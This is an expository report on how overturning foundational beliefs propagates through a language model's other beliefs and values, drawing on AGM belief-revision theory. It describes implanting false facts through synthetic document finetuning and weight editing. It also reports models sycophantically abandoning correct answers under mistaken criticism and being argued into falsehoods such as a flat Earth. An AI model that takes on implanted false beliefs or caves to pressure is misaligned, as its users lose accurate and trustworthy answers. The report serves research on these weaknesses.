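# How overturning one foundational belief changes a language model's other beliefs and values

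## What counts as a belief, a value and a foundational belief in a language model

Belief revision is how an agent changes its beliefs in response to new information. Philosophers and logicians have studied it for decades, mostly with an idealised human reasoner in mind. Machine learning researchers took it up around 2020, when they began looking for ways to correct what a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) takes to be true without retraining the whole model. Beliefs depend on one another, so changing one calls for changes to others. Some beliefs support so many others that overturning them would change much of what a model asserts about the world, and perhaps also what it treats as good or permissible.

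Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, taught a language model false claims, including that Isaac Newton found gravity to weaken with the cube of distance (F = Gm₁m₂/r³) instead of the square. If a model accepts this, then under its new law, doubling the distance between two bodies cuts their attraction to an eighth instead of a quarter. The difference between the Moon's pull on the near and far sides of the Earth, which causes tides, falls off with the fourth power of distance instead of the third. The new law disrupts orbits most. Toxvaerd (2022), in *Planetary systems with forces other than gravitational forces*, simulated a thousand loose bodies under an inverse-cube force, and they merged or flew apart without forming a planetary system. When Toxvaerd switched an existing system to the new law, one planet fell into its sun at a force strength of 1,228.75 (in the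 simulation's units) and escaped at 1,228.5.

A model that accepts an inverse cube law of gravity should still believe that Paris is the capital of France, but it is harder to say what it should believe about the length of the year. Under this law, the period of a planet on a circular orbit is proportional to the square of its distance from the Sun. If we choose the constant G so that the Sun pulls on the Earth exactly as it does now, the year is still 365 days, but Jupiter takes about 27 years to orbit the Sun instead of 12, and a person on the ground weighs over twenty thousand times as much. If we choose G to preserve people's weight, the year is no longer 365 days. Weight also affects air pressure, and therefore the temperature at which water boils at sea level, which had seemed unrelated to the law. We could also keep every observed orbit and suppose that some other force holds the planets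 in place. Slocum and colleagues raise the puzzle about the year, and it is one reason they taught the model a several-paragraph description of a world where the claim is true, rather than a single sentence stating it.

### Weights, prompts and three ways to change a fact

A language model takes in text and computes how likely each possible word or word fragment is to come next. It does this using *weights*, numbers that are set during training and don't change when the model is used. The model that Slocum and colleagues used most has about 70 billion weights. The *prompt* is the text that a user or developer gives the model before it answers. *Finetuning* adjusts the weights through further training on a smaller body of text. *Activations* are the intermediate results the model computes as it processes a text, so they differ from one text to the next. A *probe* is a simple classifier that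 researchers fit to activations, for instance to tell statements the model treats as true from those it treats as false.

There are three ways to change a fact in a language model. The first is to state the new fact in the prompt, which leaves the weights unchanged and lasts only as long as the prompt does. The second is to edit a small part of the weights. An algorithm finds the layer that links a subject to an attribute and rewrites the link, so that "the best temperature for baking a cake" leads to 450°F instead of 350°F. This method suits facts that pair a subject with an attribute, and Slocum and colleagues had to split their longer stories into single-sentence claims before they could apply it. The third is to finetune the model on documents, typically thousands of machine-written news items, textbook passages and articles that all assume the new claim is true. Researchers call this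 synthetic document finetuning.

In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) finetuned a single model on documents about thousands of false facts, with each document preceded by its fact in a labelled slot of the prompt. They wanted the model to then treat any fact in that slot as something it already knew.

### Belief, credence and value

Sutradhar and Roger say that a model believes a fact when it behaves as if it does. This report uses a slightly fuller definition, that a model believes a claim if it asserts the claim, reasons from it and acts on it across many contexts. The definition applies whether or not the model has a mind. Requiring many contexts is meant to exclude pretence. When Slocum and colleagues instructed a model to pretend that a false fact was true, it kept up the pretence well on direct questions but poorly once they also told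 it to scrutinise its own reasoning. Some cases are still mixed, such as a model finetuned on the cube law that used it to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that contained it.

Beliefs also come in degrees. A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability between 0 and 1, and it is not obvious where to find one in a language model. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) point out in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that a model can express 80% confidence in an answer by giving that answer a probability of 80%, or by giving a probability near 100% to a statement that it is 80% sure. Editing one of these probabilities may leave the other unchanged.

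Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether a single credence lies behind a model's various answers. They took 500 cases in each of three settings: whether to screen a patient for kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would give the higher result. For each case they put 16 questions to the model. Three asked how likely the event was and thirteen asked for a decision, such as whether to take a bet at given odds. They then supposed that one hidden number z, between 0 and 1, drove all 16 answers, with decisions following the rule

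logit Pr(act) = α + β · logit(z),

where logit is the logarithm of the odds and β is positive, so that a higher credence always makes the action likelier. They inferred z from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models the predictions ordered between 80% and 95% of cases correctly. Weaker models did much worse, and often wanted a higher probability before acting when the same decision came dressed as a bet.

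This is good evidence that the concept of belief is useful for describing capable models, at least in one-off decisions about a yes-or-no question. But the evidence covers only one unknown at a time. A model could give sixteen mutually consistent answers about a patient's kidneys without connecting them to anything else it believes, and a revision to one belief can spread to others only through such connections.

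The same behavioural standard applies to values, so a model values something if its choices, recommendations and refusals favour it across many contexts. A *basic value* is one held for its own sake, such as a concern to prevent suffering. A *derived evaluation* follows from a basic value and factual beliefs. For example, if suffering is bad and lobsters can suffer, then boiling them alive is bad. A *commitment* is any belief, preference or value that a model's behaviour expresses.

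### The web of belief

The usual picture of how beliefs depend on one another comes from the American philosopher W. V. Quine. *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (Quine, 1951) describes human knowledge as a whole as a fabric that touches experience only at its edges. When an observation conflicts with the fabric, people must revise some belief, and then others connected to it, but the observation does not determine which ones. They can keep almost any statement if they change enough elsewhere, even if that means dismissing the observation as a hallucination. In practice they change as little as they can. Someone who walks down Elm Street and unexpectedly finds no brick houses will drop the belief that there are some, and leave physics alone. Logic, mathematics and basic physics lie near the centre of the fabric, and people give them up last. Yet Quine held that "no statement is immune to revision".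 He noted that some had proposed revising even the law of excluded middle, which holds that every statement is either true or false, to simplify quantum mechanics.

Baumann, in *Is Everything Revisable?*, argues that the claim that everything is revisable leads to a contradiction on either of two readings. A study of belief change needs only the weaker claim that a great many central beliefs can be overturned, as some have been in the history of physics.

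Carlson (2015), in *Logic and the Structure of the Web of Belief*, argues that losing a law of logic is disruptive because people rely on it when they infer other things. Without it, they must find new grounds for those conclusions or drop them. Carlson also shows that Quine did not equate the centre of the web with the beliefs people are least willing to revise. People are also reluctant to give up plain observations, which lie at the edge, because observations tie the whole system to the world. Generality by itself doesn't make a belief central either. Someone who stops believing that all swans are white can still believe that most of the swans they have met are white.

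That suggests a definition. A *foundational belief* is one on which many other commitments depend for their support, and it is more foundational the more of them there are and the more they matter. For factual beliefs a rough measure of the dependence of B on A is the gap

P(B | A) − P(B | not A),

the credence in B on the supposition that A is true, minus the credence in B on the supposition that A is false. A foundational belief has large gaps of this sort with many important Bs. The measure is rough because it registers any correlation, including the one between two effects of a common cause, whereas support runs in one direction.

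The gap does not depend on the credence in A, so confidence in a belief does not determine whether it is foundational. Almost everyone is certain that Madrid is the capital of Spain, but little else would have to change if it were not. A physicist may think a speculative theory is as likely to be false as true and still have years of conclusions that depend on it. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla, 2026) makes a similar distinction, but uses "centrality" for the number of beliefs that depend on a given belief and keeps "foundational" for the extreme case of beliefs that determine what counts as evidence at all.

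Sokol and colleagues then asked whether models protect the beliefs that ought to be central. They took eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors from February 2026, and spent twenty turns trying to talk each one out of claims such as "2 + 2 = 4" and "the Earth is round". They appealed to friendship and raised general doubts about whether a model can know anything, but offered no evidence against the claims. The newer models held out longer, but every model endorsed the falsehood or suspended judgment in at least one line of conversation. This is a real weakness, but it does not show that models treat central and peripheral beliefs alike, because one lapse in five runs was enough to count and the team did not apply the same pressure to a matched set of trivial claims. That comparison would be needed to test for entrenchment, the logicians' term for an ordering of beliefs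 by how reluctantly one gives them up.

### Three links along which change can travel

The connection between an overturned belief and another commitment may be **logical**, meaning that the second follows from the first. Given the cube law and the masses, the force at any distance can be calculated, so a model that accepts the law but computes the old force has made a mistake. Even a logical connection can leave more than one possible answer. Hase and colleagues give the example of learning that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. It follows that both are American, both are Canadian, or both are something else, but not which of these is true.

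More often the link is **probabilistic**, meaning that A makes B more likely without guaranteeing it. Learning that a newly discovered animal is a vertebrate should change how likely zoologists think it is to be venomous, but Hase and colleagues observe that even experts may disagree about how much. The right amount also depends on background beliefs, so two rational reasoners can draw different conclusions from the same evidence. A surprising answer from an edited model might therefore reflect either a bad revision or unusual background beliefs. The right revision is harder to determine for beliefs nearer the centre of the web. For example, Hase and colleagues ask what a model should conclude if the Moon were made of cheese. Did the Apollo astronauts bring back cheese and report it as rock? Nobody has a list of correct answers to mark the model against, and these are the hardest cases for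 any method of revision.

An **evaluative** link runs from a fact to a judgment about what is good or permitted. Someone who learns that lobsters cannot suffer loses a reason not to boil them alive, but can still care about suffering as much as before. The fact affects the judgment only in combination with a basic value, so someone indifferent to suffering could learn the same fact and change no evaluations. We therefore need to know both what a model believes and what it values to say which of its evaluations should change. The cube law has few evaluative links, beyond questions such as whether a satellite is worth its price. Slocum and colleagues note that their experiments cover isolated factual beliefs and leave normative ones for later work.

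### Agent, simulator or database

All of this assumes that a language model has something to revise, and philosophers disagree about whether it does. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) finds no strong evidence that models have the intentionality or the forms of agency that people ascribe to them. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) makes a modest case for the other side, comparing models to animals, which can be said to have beliefs that need not be just like human ones. A narrower dispute, about what kind of thing a model resembles, matters more for the study of belief change. Hase and colleagues distinguish three candidates, and when someone edits a fact and the change fails to spread, the failure means something different under each.

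If a model is like an **agent**, it has one set of beliefs that aims at truth. If such a model accepts the cube law but still gives Jupiter a twelve-year orbit, something has gone wrong. The editing method may have changed an answer without changing the belief, or the model may be bad at keeping its beliefs coherent. Hase and colleagues give a reason to suspect the method. Models learn to predict text from a fixed collection and then to give answers that human raters approve of, and neither stage requires them to revise their beliefs. A few more training steps towards a new output may therefore never use whatever ability they have to do so. If models are like agents, failures should become more common as the chain of inference gets longer, and rarer as models improve.

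Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, proposed that a model is instead a **simulator** of the many authors whose writing it learned from. On this view, the model starts with no beliefs of its own, and the text it is given determines the beliefs of a hypothetical writer. An edit made without context may then change one imagined writer and miss the others. For example, a prompt in the style of a physics exam would lead the model to simulate a different author, whose beliefs don't include the cube law. The edit should therefore fail when the voice or setting changes, even if the question stays the same and requires no inference.

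If a model is like a database, it is no surprise when editing one belief leaves related beliefs unchanged. A database stores entries but does nothing to keep them consistent. Changing the entry for gravity doesn't change the entry for Jupiter, so the people who maintain the database must change both. We would therefore expect related beliefs to fail to update as often one step from the edit as five steps away, in every voice the model uses.

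Hase and colleagues doubt that the database picture fits current chatbots, since training on human ratings pushes them towards truthful and consistent answers. Nobody knows how strong this effect is, so a single failure to spread cannot show which view is right. The pattern of failures and the work of Smolin and Wilder are more informative. We would not expect a mere store of entries to give sixteen answers that all track one number. But when Smolin and Wilder let a model reason aloud several times about the same case and then asked for a probability, about half of the variation in its replies came from which line of reasoning it had produced. Part of a model's credence therefore depends on its weights and part on the current conversation. This result is consistent with the model being either a simulator or an agent that is still undecided.

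## The logic of giving up a belief: AGM theory and tests of language models against it

To judge whether a language model has revised its beliefs well, we need a standard for good revision. Logicians usually start from AGM theory, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), their model and later models based on it still form the core of the field.

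A traveller believes that a guidebook is reliable (r). Because of what she read in it, she also believes that the museum on an island opens on Mondays (a), the ferry there runs in winter (b) and the hotel has a lift (c). Then she learns that the author never visited the island and that the book is unreliable (¬r, or "not r"). Most people would say that she should stop believing a, b and c, without concluding that they are false. AGM theory allows her to do this but does not require it.

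### Belief sets and the revision postulates

The theory represents an agent's beliefs as a *belief set* K, a set of sentences that contains everything that follows from it. In symbols, K = Cn(K), where Cn(A) is the set of all logical consequences of A. No person has drawn every conclusion that her beliefs imply, so the philosopher Isaac Levi took a belief set to contain what someone is committed to accepting given her beliefs, whether or not she has thought of it.

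A belief set can change in three ways:

- **Expansion**, K + p, adds p and whatever then follows, and removes nothing. In symbols, K + p = Cn(K ∪ {p}).
- **Contraction**, K ÷ p, removes p, along with enough other sentences that those remaining no longer imply it.
- **Revision**, K * p, adds p and removes whatever must go to keep the result consistent.

The *Levi identity* defines revision through the other two operations:

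K * p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p.

To revise by p, an agent first gives up ¬p and then adds p. The order matters because, in classical logic, everything follows from a contradiction. If the traveller added ¬r while she still believed r, her belief set would contain every sentence in the language, and she could no longer tell which of them she had believed before.

AGM theory sets six basic conditions, or postulates, on a rational revision. Below, ∈ means "is in", ∉ means "is not in" and ⊆ means "is contained in".

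| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | K * p = Cn(K * p) | The agent accepts whatever follows from its revised beliefs. |
| Success | p ∈ K * p | The agent believes the new information. |
| Inclusion | K * p ⊆ K + p | The agent adds nothing beyond p and what follows from p and its old beliefs. |
| Vacuity | If ¬p ∉ K, then K * p = K + p | If p contradicts nothing the agent believes, it adds p and drops nothing. |
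| Consistency | K * p is consistent if p is | The agent does not end up contradicting itself, unless p is itself a contradiction. |
| Extensionality | If p and q are logically equivalent, then K * p = K * q | The wording of the news makes no difference. |

Two supplementary postulates together require that if q is consistent with one's beliefs after learning p, then learning "p and q" at once has the same result as learning p and then adding q.

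The AGM postulates are based on the idea that an agent should change its beliefs as little as the news allows. *Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change a la Darwiche and Pearl* (2025) calls this the principle of minimal change. But the postulates enforce it only weakly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that an agent satisfies them even if it responds to any news that contradicts its beliefs by forgetting everything except the news and its consequences. For example, the traveller could forget that Paris is the capital of France when she learns that her guidebook is unreliable, without breaking any of the rules in the table.

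Logicians have proposed further conditions to rule this out. Most follow Nuel Belnap's idea that two claims are relevant to each other only if they share a basic sentence that neither can be expressed without. In 1999, Rohit Parikh used this idea to divide a belief set into separate parts, so that news about guidebooks doesn't change beliefs about capital cities. Such conditions are compatible with the AGM postulates but do not follow from them.

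### Choosing what to give up

The traveller cannot contract her belief set just by deleting r. Because she believes r, the set also contains "if the museum opens on Mondays, the guidebook is reliable", which follows logically from r. That sentence and a together imply r, so she must give up one of them as well. Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson proposed a three-step method for choosing what to give up, which they called *partial meet contraction*.

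1. Find every subset of K that does not imply r but would imply it if any other member of K were put back. These subsets are the *remainders*. If we ignore everything except r, a, b and c, there are eight, one for each combination of truth and falsity that a, b and c could have if the guidebook is unreliable. One remainder contains a, b and c. Another contains "a is true exactly when r is", and the same for b and c.
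2. Pick the remainders most worth keeping. A *selection function* represents this choice.
3. Keep only the sentences that all the chosen remainders share.

The traveller then adds ¬r. If she chose only the remainder that contains a, b and c, she still believes all three. If she chose only the one in which a, b and c are each true exactly when r is, she concludes that the museum is shut on Mondays, the ferry stops in winter and the hotel has no lift. If she chose all eight, she has no opinion about any of these. She can choose one or more of the eight remainders in 255 ways. Each leads to different final beliefs, and all 255 results satisfy the six postulates.

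Neither extreme works as a general policy. After a revision like this one, an agent that always chose a single remainder would have an opinion on every question its language can express, including questions it had never considered. If it instead always chose all of them, it would forget about Paris.

Gärdenfors proposed a more orderly way to choose, based on *epistemic entrenchment*, a ranking of beliefs by their value in inquiry and deliberation. An agent gives up the least entrenched beliefs first. Laws of nature should generally rank above single observations because they explain more. Write p ≤ q if p is at most as entrenched as q, and p < q if q is more entrenched. Gärdenfors required the ranking to be transitive. A belief never ranks above anything it implies, since an agent cannot give up the consequence and keep the belief. "p and q" ranks as high as the less entrenched of p and q.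 Sentences the agent does not believe rank at the bottom, and only logical truths rank at the top. Every belief except a truth of logic can therefore be overturned, which is almost Quine's view.

Given a ranking, the rule for contraction is that a belief q survives the removal of p (where p is not a logical truth) exactly when

p < (p or q).

When the traveller gives up r ("the guidebook is reliable"), she keeps a ("the museum opens on Mondays") if "r or a" is more entrenched than r. If the guidebook is her only source for the opening hours, she loses her grounds for "r or a" along with her grounds for r, so the two rank equally and she drops a. If she has also visited the museum on a Monday, she has separate support for "r or a" and keeps a. Contraction by this rule is equivalent to partial meet contraction with a selection function that follows a transitive ranking of the remainders.

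Entrenchment does not protect a belief from new information that directly contradicts it, because the success postulate requires the agent to accept that information. An agent that learns gravity follows an inverse-cube law must accept this, however entrenched its belief in the inverse-square law was. The entrenchment ranking determines which other beliefs the agent gives up, for instance whether it keeps its beliefs about people's weight or the length of the year.

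### Where an agent keeps its reasons

The traveller's belief set does not record why she believes a. A second traveller might also believe r, a, b and c, but have checked a, b and c herself. The same sentences follow from both women's beliefs, so their belief sets are identical, even though they should react differently to the news about the guidebook.

A *belief base* can tell them apart. It is a set of sentences that need not contain its own consequences. It holds only the beliefs an agent has independently of others, and everything else the agent believes is derived from it. The first traveller's base contains

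r, r → a, r → b, r → c,

where r → a means "if the guidebook is reliable, the museum opens on Mondays". She believes this conditional because she has read the page about the museum. The second traveller's base contains r, a, b and c. When both learn ¬r, the first removes r and keeps the three conditionals. Those no longer imply anything about museums, ferries or lifts, so a, b and c are gone. The second traveller removes r and keeps the rest.

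The choice between the two representations became part of a dispute about rational belief in general. On the *foundations* theory, an agent should keep track of its reasons. *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision* (Doyle, 1992) says that such an agent holds a belief if and only if it has a satisfactory justification for it. The truth maintenance system, a program Doyle built along these lines in 1979, stored each statement with the statements that justified it. When a statement was withdrawn, the program also withdrew any others left without a justification. Given the traveller's reasons, it would have dropped a, b and c.

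On the *coherence* theory, only a belief's fit with the agent's other beliefs matters, not its history. Gilbert Harman argued in 1986 that people rarely remember their original reasons for a belief, and that requiring them to would be too demanding. *The dynamics of belief systems* (Gärdenfors 2011, first published in 1990) also favours the coherence theory. A coherence theorist can still explain the two travellers by giving them different entrenchment rankings, as above, but the rankings must then contain the information about reasons that the belief set leaves out.

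*On the Relation Between the Coherence and Foundations Theories of Belief Revision* proves that the two theories are mathematically equivalent. The choice between them still matters, because equivalent systems can differ in what they store and how much work a revision takes. There are also doubts about whether AGM theory is a coherence theory. *Providing foundations for coherentism* (1999) proves that four theses commonly associated with coherentism are incompatible with logically closed belief sets. Closure adds sentences such as "either Paris or Rome is the capital of France" to a belief set. People believe this sentence only because they believe that Paris is the capital, and no coherentist thinks that such a sentence helps to justify anything.

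Pollock and Gillies, in *Belief Revision and Epistemology*, go further and argue that no set of postulates about belief sets can work. They think a theory of revision must also refer to the arguments behind an agent's beliefs, because later information can defeat an argument without contradicting its conclusion. In the guidebook example, the news about the author contradicts nothing the traveller believes about the museum, but it removes her reason for those beliefs.

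Training a language model produces no separate list of which claims support which. A model that learned a, b and c from a source that later proves unreliable may have stored them without any link to that source. It would then be in the position of the second traveller, except that it never checked anything. Harman's point about forgotten reasons implies that people can be in this position too.

### Getting a belief back

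Contraction has its own postulates. The most disputed is *Recovery*:

K ⊆ (K ÷ p) + p.

It requires that an agent which gives up p and later believes it again also regains every other belief it lost in giving up p. This seems right for the traveller. Whichever remainders she picks, she keeps the conditional "if the guidebook is reliable, the museum opens on Mondays". If she learns that a rival publisher invented the story about the author, she believes r again and regains a, b and c with it.

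In other cases, Recovery gives implausible results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who reads in a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then learns that the book is a novel. She stops believing that Cleopatra had any children. Later a reliable source tells her that Cleopatra did have a child. Under Recovery she must now believe in both the son and the daughter again, although the novel is still her only ground for believing in either. Closure causes this problem. Because she once believed in the son, her belief set contained "if Cleopatra had a child, she had a son", and under Recovery she must keep this sentence when she gives up the belief that Cleopatra had a child. In a similar case, someone believes that George is a mass murderer and therefore a criminal. She gives up the belief that he is a criminal, then learns that he is a shoplifter.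 Shoplifters are criminals, so under Recovery she must again believe that he is a mass murderer.

Partial meet contraction on a belief base does not satisfy Recovery, so it avoids both problems if the base leaves out the stray conditionals. Nobody has found a good replacement for Recovery for belief sets. Hans Rott and Maurice Pagnucco studied a stricter rule, *severe withdrawal*, under which q survives the removal of p only if q is more entrenched than p. This rule avoids Recovery, but it means that for any two beliefs that are not logical truths, giving up at least one of them requires giving up the other too. Someone who believes that her car is parked outside and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest* should be able to give up either belief and keep the other, but severe withdrawal lets her do this for only one of the two at most.

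### Revising more than once

The postulates so far cover a single change. A real agent, or a language model in a long conversation, revises again and again, and each revision can alter not only what it believes but also how readily it would give up each belief next time. Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl proposed four more postulates in 1997:

- **DP1.** If q implies p, then (K * p) * q = K * q. Learning something and then something more specific comes to the same as learning the specific thing straight away.
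- **DP2.** If q implies ¬p, then (K * p) * q = K * q. When later news contradicts earlier news, the agent ends up as if the earlier news had never come.
- **DP3.** If K * q implies p, then (K * p) * q implies p. If learning q would lead the agent to believe p, then learning p beforehand does not prevent this.
- **DP4.** If K * q does not imply ¬p, then (K * p) * q does not imply ¬p. If p would still be possible after learning q, then learning p beforehand does not rule it out.

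All four follow from one account of how an agent revises its beliefs. The agent ranks the ways the world might be from most to least plausible. When it learns p, it moves the worlds where p is true up relative to the others and keeps the order within each group the same.

DP2 gives a sensible result when the traveller hears first that the guidebook is unreliable and then that it is reliable after all, because she ends up with exactly the beliefs she started with. But it can also make an agent give up too many beliefs. Suppose a tourist with no opinions about the island reads, in one message, that the museum opens on Mondays and the ferry runs in winter. He then finds the museum shut on a Monday. This contradicts the message as a whole, so DP2 requires him to believe what he would if he had never read it, and he loses his belief about the ferry. If the two claims had come in separate messages,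 the four postulates would have let him keep that belief. How much one error in a message should count against the rest depends on how the claims are connected, but DP2 gives the same result however they are connected. Logicians have proposed many ways to shift the ranking, and they disagree widely about which are adequate.

### What the theory leaves open

AGM theory specifies how to use an entrenchment ranking but gives very little guidance on where to get one. Almeida and Casals (2026) list this among the main obstacles to building the theory into a working system in *From Doyle to AGM*, since designers would need to obtain the ranking from users, data or experts. They also note that exact AGM revision is generally co-NP-complete, which means no known algorithm handles every large case in a reasonable time. Practical systems therefore have to approximate it, and may lose the guarantees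 that made the theory attractive.

The theory also assumes that the agent has already decided to accept the news. This assumption, called success, is the most controversial revision postulate, because some claims are so implausible that a sensible agent would reject them whatever the source. Logicians have developed versions of the theory that drop it. In Makinson's *screened revision*, the agent has a protected set of core beliefs and rejects any news that conflicts with them. In *semi-revision*, the agent compares the news with the beliefs it contradicts and gives up whichever it values less.

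The effect of new information also depends on whether it corrects a mistake or reports a change in the world. If the traveller learns that her guidebook was never reliable, she loses her reason for a, b and c. If she learns that it became unreliable last month under a careless new editor, her edition from last year is as reliable as before. Logicians call the second case *updating*, which follows different rules. A language model's beliefs go out of date all the time, so many of the corrections it receives are updates in this sense.

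In AGM theory, an agent either believes a sentence or does not, though some beliefs are harder to give up than others. An agent with credences could instead react to the news about the guidebook by lowering its confidence in a, b and c by different amounts, as Bayesian updating prescribes. Joining the two approaches has proved difficult. An older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* connects this difficulty with two paradoxes. In a lottery with a thousand tickets and one winner, someone can be 99.9% sure that any given ticket will lose. If that is enough for belief, she must, by closure, believe that every ticket will lose, although she knows that one will win. In the preface paradox, an author believes every statement in her book but also believes, from experience, that the book contains at least one error.

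AGM theory only partly fits values, even though it began in law. Logicians have extended it to preferences by using sentences of the form "p is at least as good as q", which an agent can revise as it revises beliefs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this seems to require some changes to the model. The extension also deals mainly with agents that adopt a new preference directly, rather than agents whose evaluations change because a factual belief did, as in the lobster example. A belief base could represent that case if it contained the basic value and the factual belief, and the evaluation were derived from them. A closed set that mixed facts and evaluations would leave the outcome undetermined, as it did in the example of a, b and c.

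### Testing models within a conversation

*AGM-Bench*, a benchmark from 2026, tests language models against the postulates using 2,400 artificial reasoning scenarios. In each, a model draws conclusions and then receives new information that may contradict them. The seven models tested nearly always satisfied Success and Consistency, meaning that they accepted the new information and did not contradict themselves. They systematically violated Inclusion, which the benchmark uses to test for minimal change, and Preservation, which it uses to test whether unrelated beliefs stay stable. When several revisions followed one another, the models both held on to retracted information and gave up beliefs that the new evidence did not affect. Two models trained to reason at length, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, did better on single revisions but got worse faster than ordinary chat models as revisions accumulated.

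On the textbook definition, an agent cannot violate Inclusion when the news contradicts its beliefs, because K + p then contains every sentence. A model violates Inclusion only if it receives compatible news and adds something that does not follow from it. Preservation in the benchmark's sense is stricter than anything in the six basic postulates, which permit an agent to forget about Paris. It is still a reasonable requirement, and failing it matters more than failing Inclusion when a foundational belief is overturned, because a large revision gives a model more chances to lose beliefs it should have kept. Both named reasoning models date from early 2025, so later models may do better.

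*DeltaLogic* isolates the first of the two mistakes, which it calls inertia. The benchmark takes logic problems from existing collections and slightly changes a premise, which may change the right answer. Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, solved 20 of 30 problems before the change and 14 afterwards. In the cases where the answer should have changed, its inertia rate was 60%. Phi-4-mini, which is larger but still small, scored 95% before and 85% after. These figures are rough because there were so few problems, but they suggest that a model can be good at drawing conclusions from fixed premises and worse at withdrawing those conclusions when a premise changes.

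An earlier test shows how hard it is to say what the right revision is. *Belief Revision* (Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2024) introduces Belief-R, a set of questions based on a psychological experiment on how people take back inferences. A typical question begins with the premises "if she has an essay to finish, she will study late in the library" and "she has an essay to finish", from which the model concludes that she will study late. The model then reads a third premise. Given "if the library stays open, she will study late in the library", most people stop being sure, because the library might be closed. Given "if she has some textbooks to read, she will study late in the library", they keep the conclusion. Human annotators decided that the model should take back its conclusion in 1,074 cases and keep it in 670. The score is the average of the accuracies on the two groups.

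Of about thirty models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Sonnet, the best scored around 50%. A model that never took back a conclusion would also score 50%, as would one that always did, because each would get every question in one group right and every question in the other wrong. Most of the smaller models hardly ever took back a conclusion. The models that did so more often also tended to take back conclusions they should have kept. Asking the models to reason step by step made little difference.

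But the models were asked what *necessarily* followed if the premises were true. In classical logic, it follows in both cases that she will study late. The premise about the library contradicts nothing, so Vacuity requires the model to keep its conclusion. People withdraw the conclusion because they take the new premise as a hint that the first one was incomplete, and that having an essay leads to studying late only if the library is open. This is a sensible way to interpret a speaker, and it is close to what Pollock and Gillies mean by a defeated argument. Some of the errors on Belief-R were therefore made by models that applied the AGM rule correctly but missed the hint. All the models are at least two years old, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

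### Reversals under mistaken criticism

A model that believed whatever it heard would satisfy Success perfectly, so the high scores on that postulate are only partly reassuring. *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (Bui, 2026) measured how often five Gemini models abandoned correct work because a simulated user wrongly complained about it. In one test, the models judged whether a piece of code met each of its requirements, read a complaint that named no failing case, and judged again. They reversed 744 of 6,074 correct judgments that a requirement was met, or 12.2%. Their confidence fell about as much on requirements the code met as on those it did not, and the strongest models lost more confidence where they had been right than where they had been wrong.

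Reversals were more common on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of difficult academic questions. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite gave up 70.2% of its correct answers under mistaken criticism, and 3.5 Flash gave up 66.2%. The rate was 35.0% for 3.6 Flash, 20.0% for 3.8 Flash and 7.5% for 4.0 Argon, the most capable of the five. On other problems, the rate did not fall as steadily with capability. In one of the two sets of coding problems, 4.0 Argon reversed 10.4% of its correct judgments, while 3.8 Flash reversed 6.6%.

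Bui then had the models write down their main claims before they saw the complaint, with the evidence for each and a confidence between 0 and 1. Bui also instructed them to use this record by keeping a well-supported claim when a complaint was vague and checking it when the complaint was specific. This cut reversals in the code test from 12.2% to 0.02%. Simply telling the models to be stubborn also reduced reversals, but only because they began to reject valid corrections.

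In a comparison on professional reports and calculations, the record protected good drafts best when the models wrote it before seeing the criticism and included confidence numbers. Without a record, the models spoiled 41 of 75 good drafts (54.7%) in response to mistaken criticism. They spoiled 45.3% when they wrote the full record after reading the criticism, apparently because they adjusted it to agree with the critic, and 42.7% when they wrote it beforehand without confidence numbers. With the full record written beforehand, they spoiled 12.0% and still fixed 23 of the 25 drafts that really were flawed, compared with 24 without a record. On several other tasks, adding evidence to a record that already had confidence numbers gave no further improvement, except where the evidence was a concrete check such as a passed test.

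Most of the benefit came from the record's numbers, which marked the claims the model should give up last. This makes the record much closer to an entrenchment ranking than to Doyle's truth maintenance system, although it stores reasons as Doyle's system does. The result suggests that these models can follow such a ranking when given one but do not keep to one on their own under pressure. Bui tested only Gemini models, and the mistaken complaints were mostly short and vague, whereas real users often mix good points with bad ones.

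Sokol and colleagues' conversations with models support the same conclusion. The newer models usually resisted appeals to friendship, but general arguments about knowledge still persuaded them. A model would first agree that its confidence only reflected statistics in its training text, then apply this to the particular claim, and finally withdraw the claim. An agent guided by entrenchment would have given up the philosophical premise instead, since "the Earth is round" ought to be far harder to give up than a premise accepted a few turns earlier. It could also have admitted that it had no answer to the argument and kept its belief anyway.

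A model's behavior after it gives in is harder to interpret. Once GPT-4o had agreed that the Earth is flat, it explained that ships shrink into the distance instead of dipping below the horizon, and that the Sun moves overhead like a lamp across a ceiling. A revised belief about the Earth's shape would require changes like these, but a model that was only playing along would also write them. Sokol and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot rule out pretence that the model doesn't announce.

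## Replacing a whole theory: explanatory coherence and the chemical revolution

Late in the eighteenth century, chemists gave up a theory that had organised most of their subject. They had believed that everything that burns contains an invisible substance, phlogiston, which escapes during burning. They thought metals contained it too, and that a metal heated in air lost its phlogiston and became a powder called a calx. According to Mapping Ignorance's *Is water H₂O?*, chemists also used the theory to explain why a calx heated with charcoal turned back into metal, saying that the charcoal restored its phlogiston. Antoine Lavoisier argued that phlogiston did not exist, and that burning bodies and heated metals take in a part of the air, which he named oxygen.

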